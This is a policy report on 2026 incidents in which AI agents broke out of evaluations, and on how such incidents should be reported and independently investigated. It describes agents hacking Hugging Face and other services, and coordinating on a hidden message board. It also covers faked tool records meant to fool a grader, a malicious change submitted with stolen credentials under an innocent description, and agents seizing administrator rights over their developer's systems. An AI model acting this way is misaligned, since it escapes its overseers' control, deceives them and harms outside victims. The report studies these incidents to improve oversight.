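It also calls for root-cause analysis, which means finding out why the immediate fault was possible and why nobody caught it. In Irregular's case, the immediate fault was a live connection. Investigators would also need to find out why two companies relied on a description of the network instead of testing it, since closing the connection would not have changed that habit.

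Before agents restart, the operator should rebuild from versions it has verified, fix or report any flaw the agents used, and confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. It should also test whether the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agents' actions. Then it should record who decided to resume and what risk they accepted. If the incident happened during training, the repair must not teach the model to make the same behaviour harder to detect, which could happen if training penalised only the attempts that monitors caught.

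OpenAI fell short of this standard in July, when it resumed evaluations before it understood the earlier warnings. The agents then recreated their message board in a different form, according to Raftari. Even a replay of the earlier activity, which tests only the old route, might have missed the new board. The operator should combine a replay with a new escape test.

The guidance leaves the decision to resume with senior leadership, according to The Vanguard USA. For tier 3 and 4 evaluations, leadership's agreement should be required but not enough on its own. The outside body approved the run on evidence that the incident has contradicted, so its approval should lapse until it has seen the new results.

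Under the practices, the operator should notify every party whose systems the agents compromised or exploited, including those that were not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with each party's security staff. In OpenAI's case, these parties would include Hugging Face, Modal's customer and the holders of the four accounts on other services. After meeting its legal duties, the operator should also voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to NIST and the NSA, and tell the public where appropriate. Although the practices are voluntary, National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably.

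### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

On October 4, 2026, President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. After Anthropic's disclosures of October 9, the task force said that AI developers must immediately report incidents involving their models and remedy the harm. It called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. RMF24 adds that the task force expects redress for those affected and cooperation with federal and state law enforcement, and that it will not tolerate late reports. Neither account mentions a penalty, and UA.News found no explanation of how the government would monitor compliance.

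At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force asked Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The separate guidance of October 16 covers agents that cross their operators' limits, while the task force also wants reports of jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safeguards. According to MeriTalk, Clayton said on October 17 that the reporting process was still under development and that the task force was considering mandatory reporting. The task force's recommendations are due on February 1, 2027, 120 days after its creation.

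The process will need to define when "immediately" begins. If the period starts when a developer detects an incident, Anthropic could have met the demand over the police tip even though it noticed nothing for 72 days. The process will also need to cover evaluators and suppliers. Clayton said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." This places responsibility on the developer but does not settle who should report a problem that a contractor discovers first.

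Existing cybersecurity rules would not fill this gap. Only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. A planned rule would give critical-infrastructure organisations 72 hours to report a substantial incident, but it was still under White House review on November 11, as MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported. The rule would mainly apply to victims of attacks, so it would do little to make an evaluator report an incident it caused. A Senate bill mentioned by The Vanguard USA would set the same 72-hour limit for the Pentagon's large AI suppliers.

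An earlier proposal, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), would require developers to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. It defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in the developer's "national security case" for the system. The definition is attractive because it would cover a failed safeguard before anyone suffered harm. But developers would prepare these cases before public deployment, so a model in early testing might not have one.

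### California, New York and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), known as SB 53, and the EU's AI Act already require developers of the most capable models to report some incidents. New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 1, 2027. A voluntary code of practice, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, supplements the EU act and sets more precise deadlines. These duties fall on the model's developer, so they would not require an outside evaluator such as AISI, or a supplier such as Irregular, to report anything.

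| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Trigger | Death or injury from loss of control or tampering with or theft of model weights; catastrophic harm; or deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Closely follows California's | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The code also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches |
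| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Without undue delay. Under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
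| Duty to tell the victim | None | None | None |

Suppose an outside evaluator in California is testing an unreleased model for a developer that the three laws cover. The agent finds an open connection, guesses a password at a small Belgian retailer and copies 400 customers' names and addresses. The evaluator stops it an hour later. Nobody is hurt, and the retailer spends $60,000 on the clean-up.

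The developer would not have to report this under SB 53. Nobody was killed or injured, the damage was far below the law's catastrophic threshold of $1 billion, and the agent did not deceive the developer. New York's amended law would not require a report either once it takes effect. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was broader. It also covered a model acting without a user's request, if this provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A prosecutor could have argued that the retailer's case met that test.

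In Europe, whether and how soon a developer must report depends on whether copying 400 records counts as a serious cybersecurity breach or a breach of the law protecting personal data. A developer that follows the code must report the first within five days and the second within 15, though it could plausibly argue that the intrusion was too small to qualify. The code covers a model's whole life, including the period before release, but a developer that has not signed it and never offers the model in Europe might argue that it has no reporting duty there.

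None of the three AI laws would require anyone to tell the retailer. European data-protection law would require the retailer to notify its regulator of a personal-data breach within 72 hours, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. In serious cases, it would also have to tell its customers. But the 72 hours begin only when the retailer learns of the breach, so its customers' protection could depend on the evaluator or developer telling it. The evaluator may also have data-protection duties over the copied records, though these vary with its role and location.

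The result might change in California if the agent had falsified its logs. SB 53 covers a model that uses deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, unless the test was designed to elicit deception. The deception must also show materially increased catastrophic risk, and misleading an outside evaluator may not count as deceiving the developer. OpenAI's agents faked records in OpenAI's own test, so the deception clause seems the most likely basis for a duty to report the Hugging Face incident. Casar writes that OpenAI's reply to his questions named no government agency with which it had shared information.

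These laws have narrow triggers because they are meant to warn governments of catastrophic risk, and a state emergency office could do little with reports of every guessed password. A separate duty to notify affected parties would not burden that office. It could apply to any unauthorised access, regardless of harm, and bind whichever organisation first has enough information to identify the victim.

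### Candour and liability

The most useful incident report would explain what failed, when staff noticed and which warnings they dismissed, but a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. Hoefer thinks this tension will grow as reports become more detailed, and a company that expects its report to appear in court will have its lawyers write as little as possible.

*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) presents the case for leniency through two professors at the University of Virginia's business school. Timothy Laseter wants policy to maximise rapid disclosure and joint repair, and warns that companies may hide vulnerabilities if reporting them automatically brings punishment or a shutdown. Chris Parker compares incidents to product recalls, where a company may discover a defect that its customers and regulators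 cannot see. He favours a balance between voluntary action and intervention. His comparison fits Anthropic's two victims, who knew nothing until the company told them.

Leniency alone may not produce candour, though. OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in spring 2026 and chose not to disclose it, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). The company later said that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It acknowledged other cases, including an intrusion into the RubyGems software repository, only after third parties had made them public. Fear of lawsuits may have played a part, but OpenAI did not disclose promptly even though it faced no automatic penalty. In September it began publishing regular reports of unexpected model behaviour, starting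 with six cases that it said were not a complete account.

CISA can protect voluntarily submitted information from disclosure, and SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. Both rules encourage frankness with the government, but they also mean that a victim may be unable to get a report about an intrusion into its own systems. Casar says OpenAI left questions unanswered, including what happened to the credentials and data its models took. Hugging Face may have received the answer privately, but a smaller victim without a congressman asking on its behalf might not.

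A reasonable compromise would keep the analysis confidential and release the facts of the intrusion. The developer would tell every affected party when the events occurred, what the agent did on that party's systems, what data and credentials were taken, and what has happened to that data and those credentials since. Engineers' opinions about causes and criticism of colleagues could go to the government in confidence. The developer would lose that confidentiality if it failed to notify the victims on time. Evidence of what the developer knew beforehand is the hardest to categorise. Victims don't need it to secure their systems but may need it to prove negligence, so it should remain available through the courts even if a confidential report repeats it.

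Confidentiality is easier to justify for near-misses, because there is usually no victim whose claim it could weaken. According to Hoefer, GovAI, an AI governance think tank, recommends extending reporting regimes to near-misses and encouraging candid, early reports. He adds that near-misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, while an accident shows what failed once. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the slides from the May workshop, distinguishes formal notification of an authority from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. Most near-misses would suit this exchange, with less paperwork and stronger confidentiality.

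A developer might then be tempted to label a real incident a near-miss. Any event in which an agent gained access to an outsider's system, or sent something to an outsider without permission, should therefore count as an incident, however small the harm. To encourage early reports, a regulator could let developers correct a first account made in good faith without being penalised. A report of the events of May 26 would have been incomplete, but it would have given someone outside OpenAI six weeks to ask why the evaluations were continuing.

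## Commissioning an independent investigation

An organisation that reports on its own incident chooses which questions to answer. In an independent investigation, people whom the organisation neither employs nor directs answer the questions, and may also choose them. None of the reporting laws described above requires such an investigation, so in 2026 outside investigators worked by invitation, on terms they negotiated with the company they were investigating.

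### The inquiry at OpenAI

On July 29, 2026, OpenAI agreed to an outside inquiry into its agents' behavior, eight days after disclosing that they had broken into Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, who worked for METR under contract. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but the team used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

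The agreement listed seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, and any collaboration between agents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the ExploitGym test itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI also set the period under investigation, from June 26 to July 13. It said that a model first gained administrator access to the package service on June 26 and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13.

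Those dates left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the agents' takeover of more of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The agreement also excluded how well the safeguards had worked, how far the security compromise went, and how good OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs were.

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how much this selection covered, the investigators took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the selection held roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and invited the team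 back.

By the third visit the team had about 1,300 transcripts. They traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them and linked six more to a particular agent. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The sample doesn't quite establish this, since 99 matches out of 100 are compatible with a true share slightly below 95%, but the coverage was far better than before.

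The extra time also changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records, so a report written after the planned two days would have missed this.

### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, over 90% took part.

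The investigation suggested that more of the agents were mainly after the grading program than after test solutions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, published before the inquiry reported, had described their goal as stealing test solutions. An AI classifier tagged the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. Ninety-seven wanted information about the grading program or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. When the classifier had to choose one main motive, it chose the grading program for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail. If they are roughly right, keeping the answers off the internet would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

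Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but ethical doubts rarely stopped them. One refused to take part. Another asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to private data, and dropped the idea when a third agent objected. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases in which an agent considered telling a human what was happening, and none in which an agent tried. Some agents reasoned that reporting was not their job or that they had no way to do it. An evaluator could easily provide a reporting channel, although nobody knows whether agents would use it.

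At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contained falsified records of tool use. All the examples the team found were small experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic grader. The team found only rare and weak signs that agents intended to deceive people. It found no agent that had managed to rewrite its earlier records, though it could not rule this out.

OpenAI had asked whether the test contributed, and the investigators concluded that it had. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into by the required method. Agents given an impossible task searched widely for ways to cheat, which led them to the package service and to one another.

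### Using one of the suspects as an analyst

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes), far more than three people could read. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. About 5% of the agents in the attack used that model.

The results needed a lot of correction. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies by the model but were not confident they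 would have detected one.

The federal guidance of October 2026 recommends cross-checking with a different family of models. In this inquiry, that would have meant sending confidential transcripts to a competitor or running an open-weight model on OpenAI's machines. The second option seems practical, and Hugging Face had already used an open-weight model to study the same attack. Two models could still make the same mistakes, but investigators would know to read the transcripts themselves where the models disagreed.

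### Comparison with OpenAI's report

OpenAI published its own account on August 26, the same day as the outside report. OpenAI's account goes back further, to the warning signs in May, and describes what the agents reached and took. The outside investigators had no mandate to examine either subject, but they examined much more closely why agents joined, how they divided the work and how they tampered with records. They also showed that OpenAI's first selection of transcripts was seriously incomplete, which OpenAI might not have discovered if nobody had asked.

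The two reports agree that the agents were preoccupied with the grading program, but this agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because OpenAI drew partly on the outsiders' work and the outsiders relied on data and explanations from OpenAI. The outsiders also did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

Neither group could experiment on the internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and told the investigators that its own researchers had no access either, so nobody could rerun it with altered evidence, as Anthropic did with its own models. Restricting access was understandable after the attack, but OpenAI could have allowed supervised experiments in a sealed environment.

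The investigators also could not rule out that agents had significantly altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on July 20, though they thought this unlikely. By July 19, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board.

### METR's proposal and the inquiry it got

METR had published a more ambitious plan on July 28, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wants developers to systematically record incidents in which agents misbehave and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them closely. METR had documented 44 such incidents across four developers in an earlier report.

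Under the proposal, investigators would examine what the agent did and why, how training produced the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. The table compares this proposal with the inquiry at OpenAI.

| METR's proposal | The inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Identify the models, the conditions and the active safeguards | Mostly done, but whether the safeguards worked was out of scope |
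| Trace how the agents' reasoning changed | Done, mainly through AI classifiers |
| Look for deception and for cooperation between agents | Done, and the source of the most detailed findings |
| Test whether the agents would do worse in other circumstances | Out of scope |
| Find the origin of the behaviour in training | Out of scope |
| Judge whether the planned remedies address the cause | Out of scope |
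| Run every model involved | Not possible for the main model |
| Obtain complete transcripts or environments | A little over 90% of the message-board activity, after three visits |
| Interview staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Search training data for similar behaviour | Not part of the inquiry |

The inquiry therefore covered much of what happened but almost nothing about why the models were disposed to act that way. One OpenAI researcher suggested that the agents may have followed one another's requests because they had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. This was a promising lead, but the investigators had no mandate to pursue it.

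METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. On that view, the inquiry was a reasonable first stage. The outside report came out 44 days after the last attack, which is quick for an event of this size. No full investigation has followed. OpenAI has since arranged two further METR assessments, but they focus on its largest reinforcement-learning run.

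Answers about training may also be harder to get than the proposal implies. Anthropic had full access to its own models and training data when it studied the biased reasoning behind Mythos 5's attack, but it found no single root cause. It did find that the behaviour had not increased during reinforcement learning, which counts against one likely explanation. An outside team with the same access might not find a root cause either, but it could tell the public whether Anthropic had investigated properly.

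### Who controlled the inquiry

Critics of commissioned investigations argue that an investigation isn't independent if the company being investigated controls its time, scope and publication. OpenAI chose the investigators, agreed to the questions, set the dates and selected the first data. It then decided whether to invite them back. The most damaging omission was probably the period after July 13, when agents took over more of OpenAI's infrastructure, because an agent that gains control of its developer's systems is at least as worrying as one that breaks into another company's.

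OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. The private version quoted more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the authors had to paraphrase others. OpenAI removed some details of how the internal model was trained and used. The authors also made changes in response to its comments on structure, emphasis and tone.

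The investigators themselves supplied some of the best evidence for the critics. They wrote that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew a report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They said these concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. Disclosing this was honest, but readers cannot tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

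Wijk and colleagues describe OpenAI's staff as forthcoming. The company answered questions during a busy period, supplied over a thousand transcripts that it attested were unredacted, and sharply raised the limits on how much data the team could process. The investigators call the exercise an "excellent precedent." OpenAI said that it made the redactions to protect intellectual property, and that the fuller data the team first requested would take substantially longer to assemble.

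OpenAI had also agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, which proved important. On August 3 the investigators asked OpenAI either to supply broader data or to accept a report that described the gaps, and OpenAI chose to accept the report. The investigators then wrote in their next draft that the transcripts contained only a minority of the activity, and OpenAI collected the larger set. Nobody can be sure that the draft changed OpenAI's mind, but a company about to publish an outside report has an obvious reason to fix a weakness that would otherwise appear in it.

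The report's opening statement on redactions served a similar purpose. According to that statement, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. Readers still have to trust the authors, but they don't have to guess whether a missing passage would have changed the result.

### METR's work at Anthropic

Anthropic engaged METR to investigate its four break-ins and announced the agreement on September 9. The terms are broader than OpenAI's because METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

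The arrangement led Anthropic to discover the fourth incident before the investigation began. Anthropic has studied that incident less thoroughly than the others, so METR's findings on it could be especially useful. Anthropic has also published the transcript of Mythos 5's attack, so people it did not choose can test its interpretation.

METR does not appear to have published any findings from this investigation yet. If the eight weeks began with the announcement, they ended in early November. METR published a report on Anthropic on November 5, but it was about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms that this was separate from the investigation of the break-ins.

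A third arrangement began in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would receive access similar to an employee's. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can challenge these in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

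These terms are better than those OpenAI gave in July, and they were hard to obtain. Reuters had reported that both companies sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic gives other evaluators fewer rights. In the lowest of its three access tiers, an evaluator carries out a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

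An embedded team could start work on the day of an incident, when the records are fresh, instead of spending a week or more negotiating access. But working alongside the staff for months may make it harder to criticise them. METR's access also excludes customer data, model architecture and legally privileged information. Excluding privileged information could matter a lot after an incident, because companies often have their lawyers direct an internal investigation, and in the United States this can make some of the resulting documents privileged. The embedded team might then be unable to read the company's frankest account of what went wrong.

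The November report shows how much redaction can limit an independent investigation. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks, which METR called "unprecedented access," but that redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR says that Anthropic removed some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the details would have shown competitors how to move faster.

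His argument is plausible for research methods, but it applies less well to an incident. Hugging Face would not become a better AI developer by learning which of its credentials an agent had copied. Terms for redaction should therefore depend on the kind of information, and a company's general interest in secrecy shouldn't be enough to justify a redaction.

### Records that must survive

An independent investigation cannot recover evidence that has disappeared. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, sets out what investigators need and sorts the causes of an incident into three kinds. System factors include the model's training data, contextual factors include what the agent encountered while working, and cognitive factors are errors in how the agent understood its task.

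System, contextual and cognitive factors may all have contributed to the Hugging Face incident. Training agents to collaborate would be a system factor. The impossible tasks and the messages from other agents were contextual factors, and the agents' mistaken belief that the grader would check their methods was a cognitive one. Investigators could identify that belief only because OpenAI had kept the agents' written reasoning, the kind of sensitive information that public incident reports usually leave out.

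To tell these causes apart, the paper recommends retaining activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. The table applies this recommendation to the evidence at OpenAI.

| Record | Why investigators need it | Its condition at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts, with reasoning | To establish what each agent did and its stated reasons | Most lacked a small part, partly because the agents' machines had reset |
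| The time of every action | To show who acted first and when staff could have intervened | Only approximate start and end times, so the team estimated the rest |
| Tool and network logs that agents cannot reach | To check whether the transcripts are true | Not among the team's main sources, although agents had falsified some tool records |
| Shared services and storage | To find communication between agents | Copied after agents had gained administrator rights |
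| The exact model, in a usable form | To test how it acts when the evidence changes | Encrypted and unavailable for experiments |
| Training data and earlier versions of the model | To look for the origin of the behaviour | Outside the inquiry's scope |

OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the time of every action within the available time and computing budget, so the investigators looked for moments when an agent had happened to see a clock and estimated the times in between. They checked this method against 20 exact times from OpenAI and found it accurate in most cases. The timestamped logs that the federal guidance recommends would have made these estimates unnecessary.

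### Terms for a credible commission

A commission is the written agreement that appoints the investigators and sets their powers. The terms below are a synthesis, based mainly on what went well or badly in the inquiries of 2026. An affected party could negotiate some of them itself, but others need a law, at least when the company refuses.

| Term | What the commission should provide | What an affected party could demand | What needs a law |
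|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of investigator | The company and the affected party both approve the choice | A right to object, as a condition of settling its claim | Appointing somebody the company has rejected |
| Funding | A fixed sum, paid in advance, that the company cannot withdraw | Payment by the company | A levy on all developers |
| Access | All records in scope, a usable copy of each model, and private staff interviews | Everything about its own systems | Entry, compulsory interviews and records held by contractors |
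| Redaction | Listed reasons only, with a note on whether each cut affects the conclusions | No redaction of facts about its own systems in its own copy | A binding decision by an outsider when the parties disagree |
| Contact with affected parties | Investigators may question them and share findings that concern them | A named contact and a chance to correct the draft | Contact with victims whom the company refuses to identify |
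| Publication | A fixed date, no veto, and a public statement of scope at the start | A copy of the report | Publication against the company's wishes |
| Remedies | A return visit to test the repairs, with published results | Proof that the company has closed the route into its systems | An order to stop testing until the repairs work |

**Choosing and paying the investigator.** Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR largely meets this standard because it is funded by donations. But OpenAI and Anthropic give it access and computing credits, which it also uses for other research, and either company can withdraw them without breaking a contract. An investigator should therefore have the computing budget for an inquiry before it starts. The choice of investigator also matters because few organisations can do this work.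 METR has now worked inside both companies, so a mistake in its methods could affect the public's understanding of incidents at both.

**Scope and time.** Investigators should be able to follow the evidence outside the agreed dates if they explain why. At OpenAI, this would have let them look at the message boards in May and the events after July 13. The commission should also entitle them to more time when their own checks show that the data are incomplete. OpenAI granted more time voluntarily, but another company could have ended the investigation after two days and published the result.

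**Affected parties.** Both main data sources for the inquiry at OpenAI came from OpenAI. Hugging Face's logs could have helped test them, because the agents had less opportunity to alter records that another company held. An affected party may also ask questions that an AI researcher would not think of, such as whether a copied customer list still exists. Investigators need the affected party's permission to use its logs, and should keep its private data out of the public report.

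No outsider examined OpenAI's repairs as part of the July inquiry. Investigators could return after about three months, when the company has had time to make changes, and repeat the replay and escape tests that it should already have run. They could report any failures to both the company and the body that authorises its evaluations.

How much an affected party can obtain depends on its bargaining power. An owner that agrees in advance to a tier 4 test has the most, because it can make these terms a condition of its permission. A victim of unplanned access has to rely on a settlement or a lawsuit. American courts can order a company to hand over relevant documents, and a company must preserve evidence once it reasonably expects to be sued. But a court may keep the documents confidential, and settlements are often secret, so the public may learn nothing even when the victim gets full answers.

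A small victim has less bargaining power. The Belgian retailer in the earlier example lost $60,000, and no company would volunteer an inquiry that uses $400,000 of computing to settle that claim. For an incident of that size, one independent engineer could check the relevant transcripts against the victim's logs in a few days and sign a short statement of facts. A full investigation makes more sense when an incident affects several organisations, when agents have tampered with the records, or when the same behaviour keeps recurring.

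Agreements also can't bind people who never signed them. The package service, the cloud provider and the contractor may each hold part of the evidence, and only a court or a public body with legal powers could make them hand it over. Employees may fear for their jobs if they contradict their employer, but a developer can promise not to punish its staff for speaking to investigators.

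## Whether a permanent board should investigate

A permanent board could have the legal powers that a private agreement lacks, and its staff could start work without negotiating terms first. The main complaint behind current proposals, as SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports, is that AI companies largely manage the investigation of break-ins by their own agents, despite a conflict of interest. The usual model for such a board is the US system for investigating air crashes.

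### How the US investigates air crashes

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. No more than three can belong to the same party. A permanent staff of about 400 does most of the board's work. Congress separated the board from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s because the department regulates aviation, and an investigator may need to criticise the regulator.

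By law, the NTSB must investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States. An event counts as an accident if someone dies or is seriously hurt, or if the aircraft is substantially damaged. The operator must notify the board immediately and preserve the wreckage and recordings. In other kinds of transport, the board has more discretion and can investigate a problem because it keeps recurring.

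Investigators can enter the site, inspect records, test equipment and issue subpoenas, which are court-enforceable orders to testify or produce evidence. They also need help from the people who built the aircraft, so the board invites the manufacturer, the airline and others with relevant technical staff to help gather facts. The board calls this the party system. Parties can't send lawyers or insurers' representatives, publish evidence on their own or join in the board's analysis, though they can submit their own view of the cause. In April 2018 the board removed Tesla as a party to its investigation of a fatal crash involving the company's driver-assistance system, because Tesla had released information about the crash. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw, but the board could still demand the company's data.

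At the end of an investigation, the board votes on the probable cause and recommends changes. It can't fine anyone, ground an aircraft or rewrite a rule. The Secretary of Transportation must answer recommendations to the department within 90 days and give reasons for rejecting any. Companies have no such deadline, but the board publishes its assessment of each response. By its own count, recipients have acted on roughly four in five recommendations.

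### What a court can use

People suing for damages over a crash cannot use the board's report, including its finding of probable cause, as evidence. They can use the investigators' factual records, and board staff may testify about facts but not give opinions. These limits let the board state a cause frankly without deciding anyone's lawsuit.

The protection covers civil claims for damages but gives no immunity from prosecution. The FBI takes the lead if the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chair, finds that a crash may have been an intentional crime. An engineer who fears a criminal charge therefore still has a reason to say little.

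A board's subpoena would not normally override legal privilege, which usually lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers. But the privilege does not cover the underlying facts or existing records. An evaluator could probably withhold a memo its lawyers commissioned on why a network was open, but not the network logs. Congress could let companies give privileged documents to a board without losing the privilege against everyone else. A 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats has a similar clause.

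### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US has already tried a version of the NTSB for computer security. President Biden ordered the Cyber Safety Review Board's creation in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set it up in February 2022. PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Establishes Cyber Safety Review Board* describes a board of up to 20 experts from government and industry, with 15 appointed by DHS at first. They served alongside their other jobs. The board could not compel anyone to testify or produce documents, and DHS influenced which cases it took. Biden ordered it to start with the SolarWinds intrusion, in which Russian hackers had entered several federal agencies' networks. DHS instead assigned it a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and the board never reviewed SolarWinds.

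Its best-known work concerned Microsoft. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen signing key to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary. The board's report, published in April 2024, found that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had cooperated voluntarily. In September 2023 it had told the public how it had probably lost the key, although it had not found the file that supposedly contained the key. It corrected that account six months later, after the board had repeatedly asked about it.

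The Microsoft review shows that a board without subpoena power can still get results, and that one member's conflict of interest need not disqualify the whole board. The deputy chair worked for Google, a Microsoft competitor, and stepped aside for the review. But Microsoft sells a great deal to the federal government, so it had strong reasons to cooperate. A small contractor that supplies test environments might refuse to cooperate.

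According to the encyclopedia entry *Cyber Safety Review Board*, news broke on January 21, 2025, that the Trump administration had dismissed every member of the board. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, an intrusion into American telephone and broadband networks, and never finished.

The dismissal was a political decision, but the board's design made it easy. The board was created by executive order, its members had no protected terms, and it had no permanent staff to continue the work without them. In *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), DHS asked Congress to put the board into law, and a Senate committee held a hearing on the board's future in January 2024, but Congress never passed the bill. The design also gave the board no subpoena power, made its members part-time and let the department control its cases, which would have limited it under any president.

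A statute gives board members only partial protection from dismissal. In May 2025 President Trump removed the NTSB's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, although the law permits removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The NTSB kept working because it had other members, a large staff and its own budget. An AI board would probably gain more from permanent staff and separate funding than from a strongly worded dismissal clause.

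### The ROOT CAUSE Act

Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on November 18, 2026. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA, the DHS cybersecurity agency. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the board would examine significant cyber incidents affecting American organisations, identify root causes and recommend ways to prevent similar incidents. The bill sets rules on membership, conflicts of interest, access to information and the protection of sensitive material. An investigation could begin only if a majority of members voted for it. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* adds that the criteria for selecting cases would be public and that Congress would regularly oversee the board.

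The board would have no power to regulate or enforce. The two accounts differ on liability. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the board's reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability, whereas ExecutiveGov writes that nobody would face liability based on its findings. Under the first version, a claimant might still be able to quote the report in court. The second version seems closer to the NTSB's rule and would do more to encourage engineers to talk.

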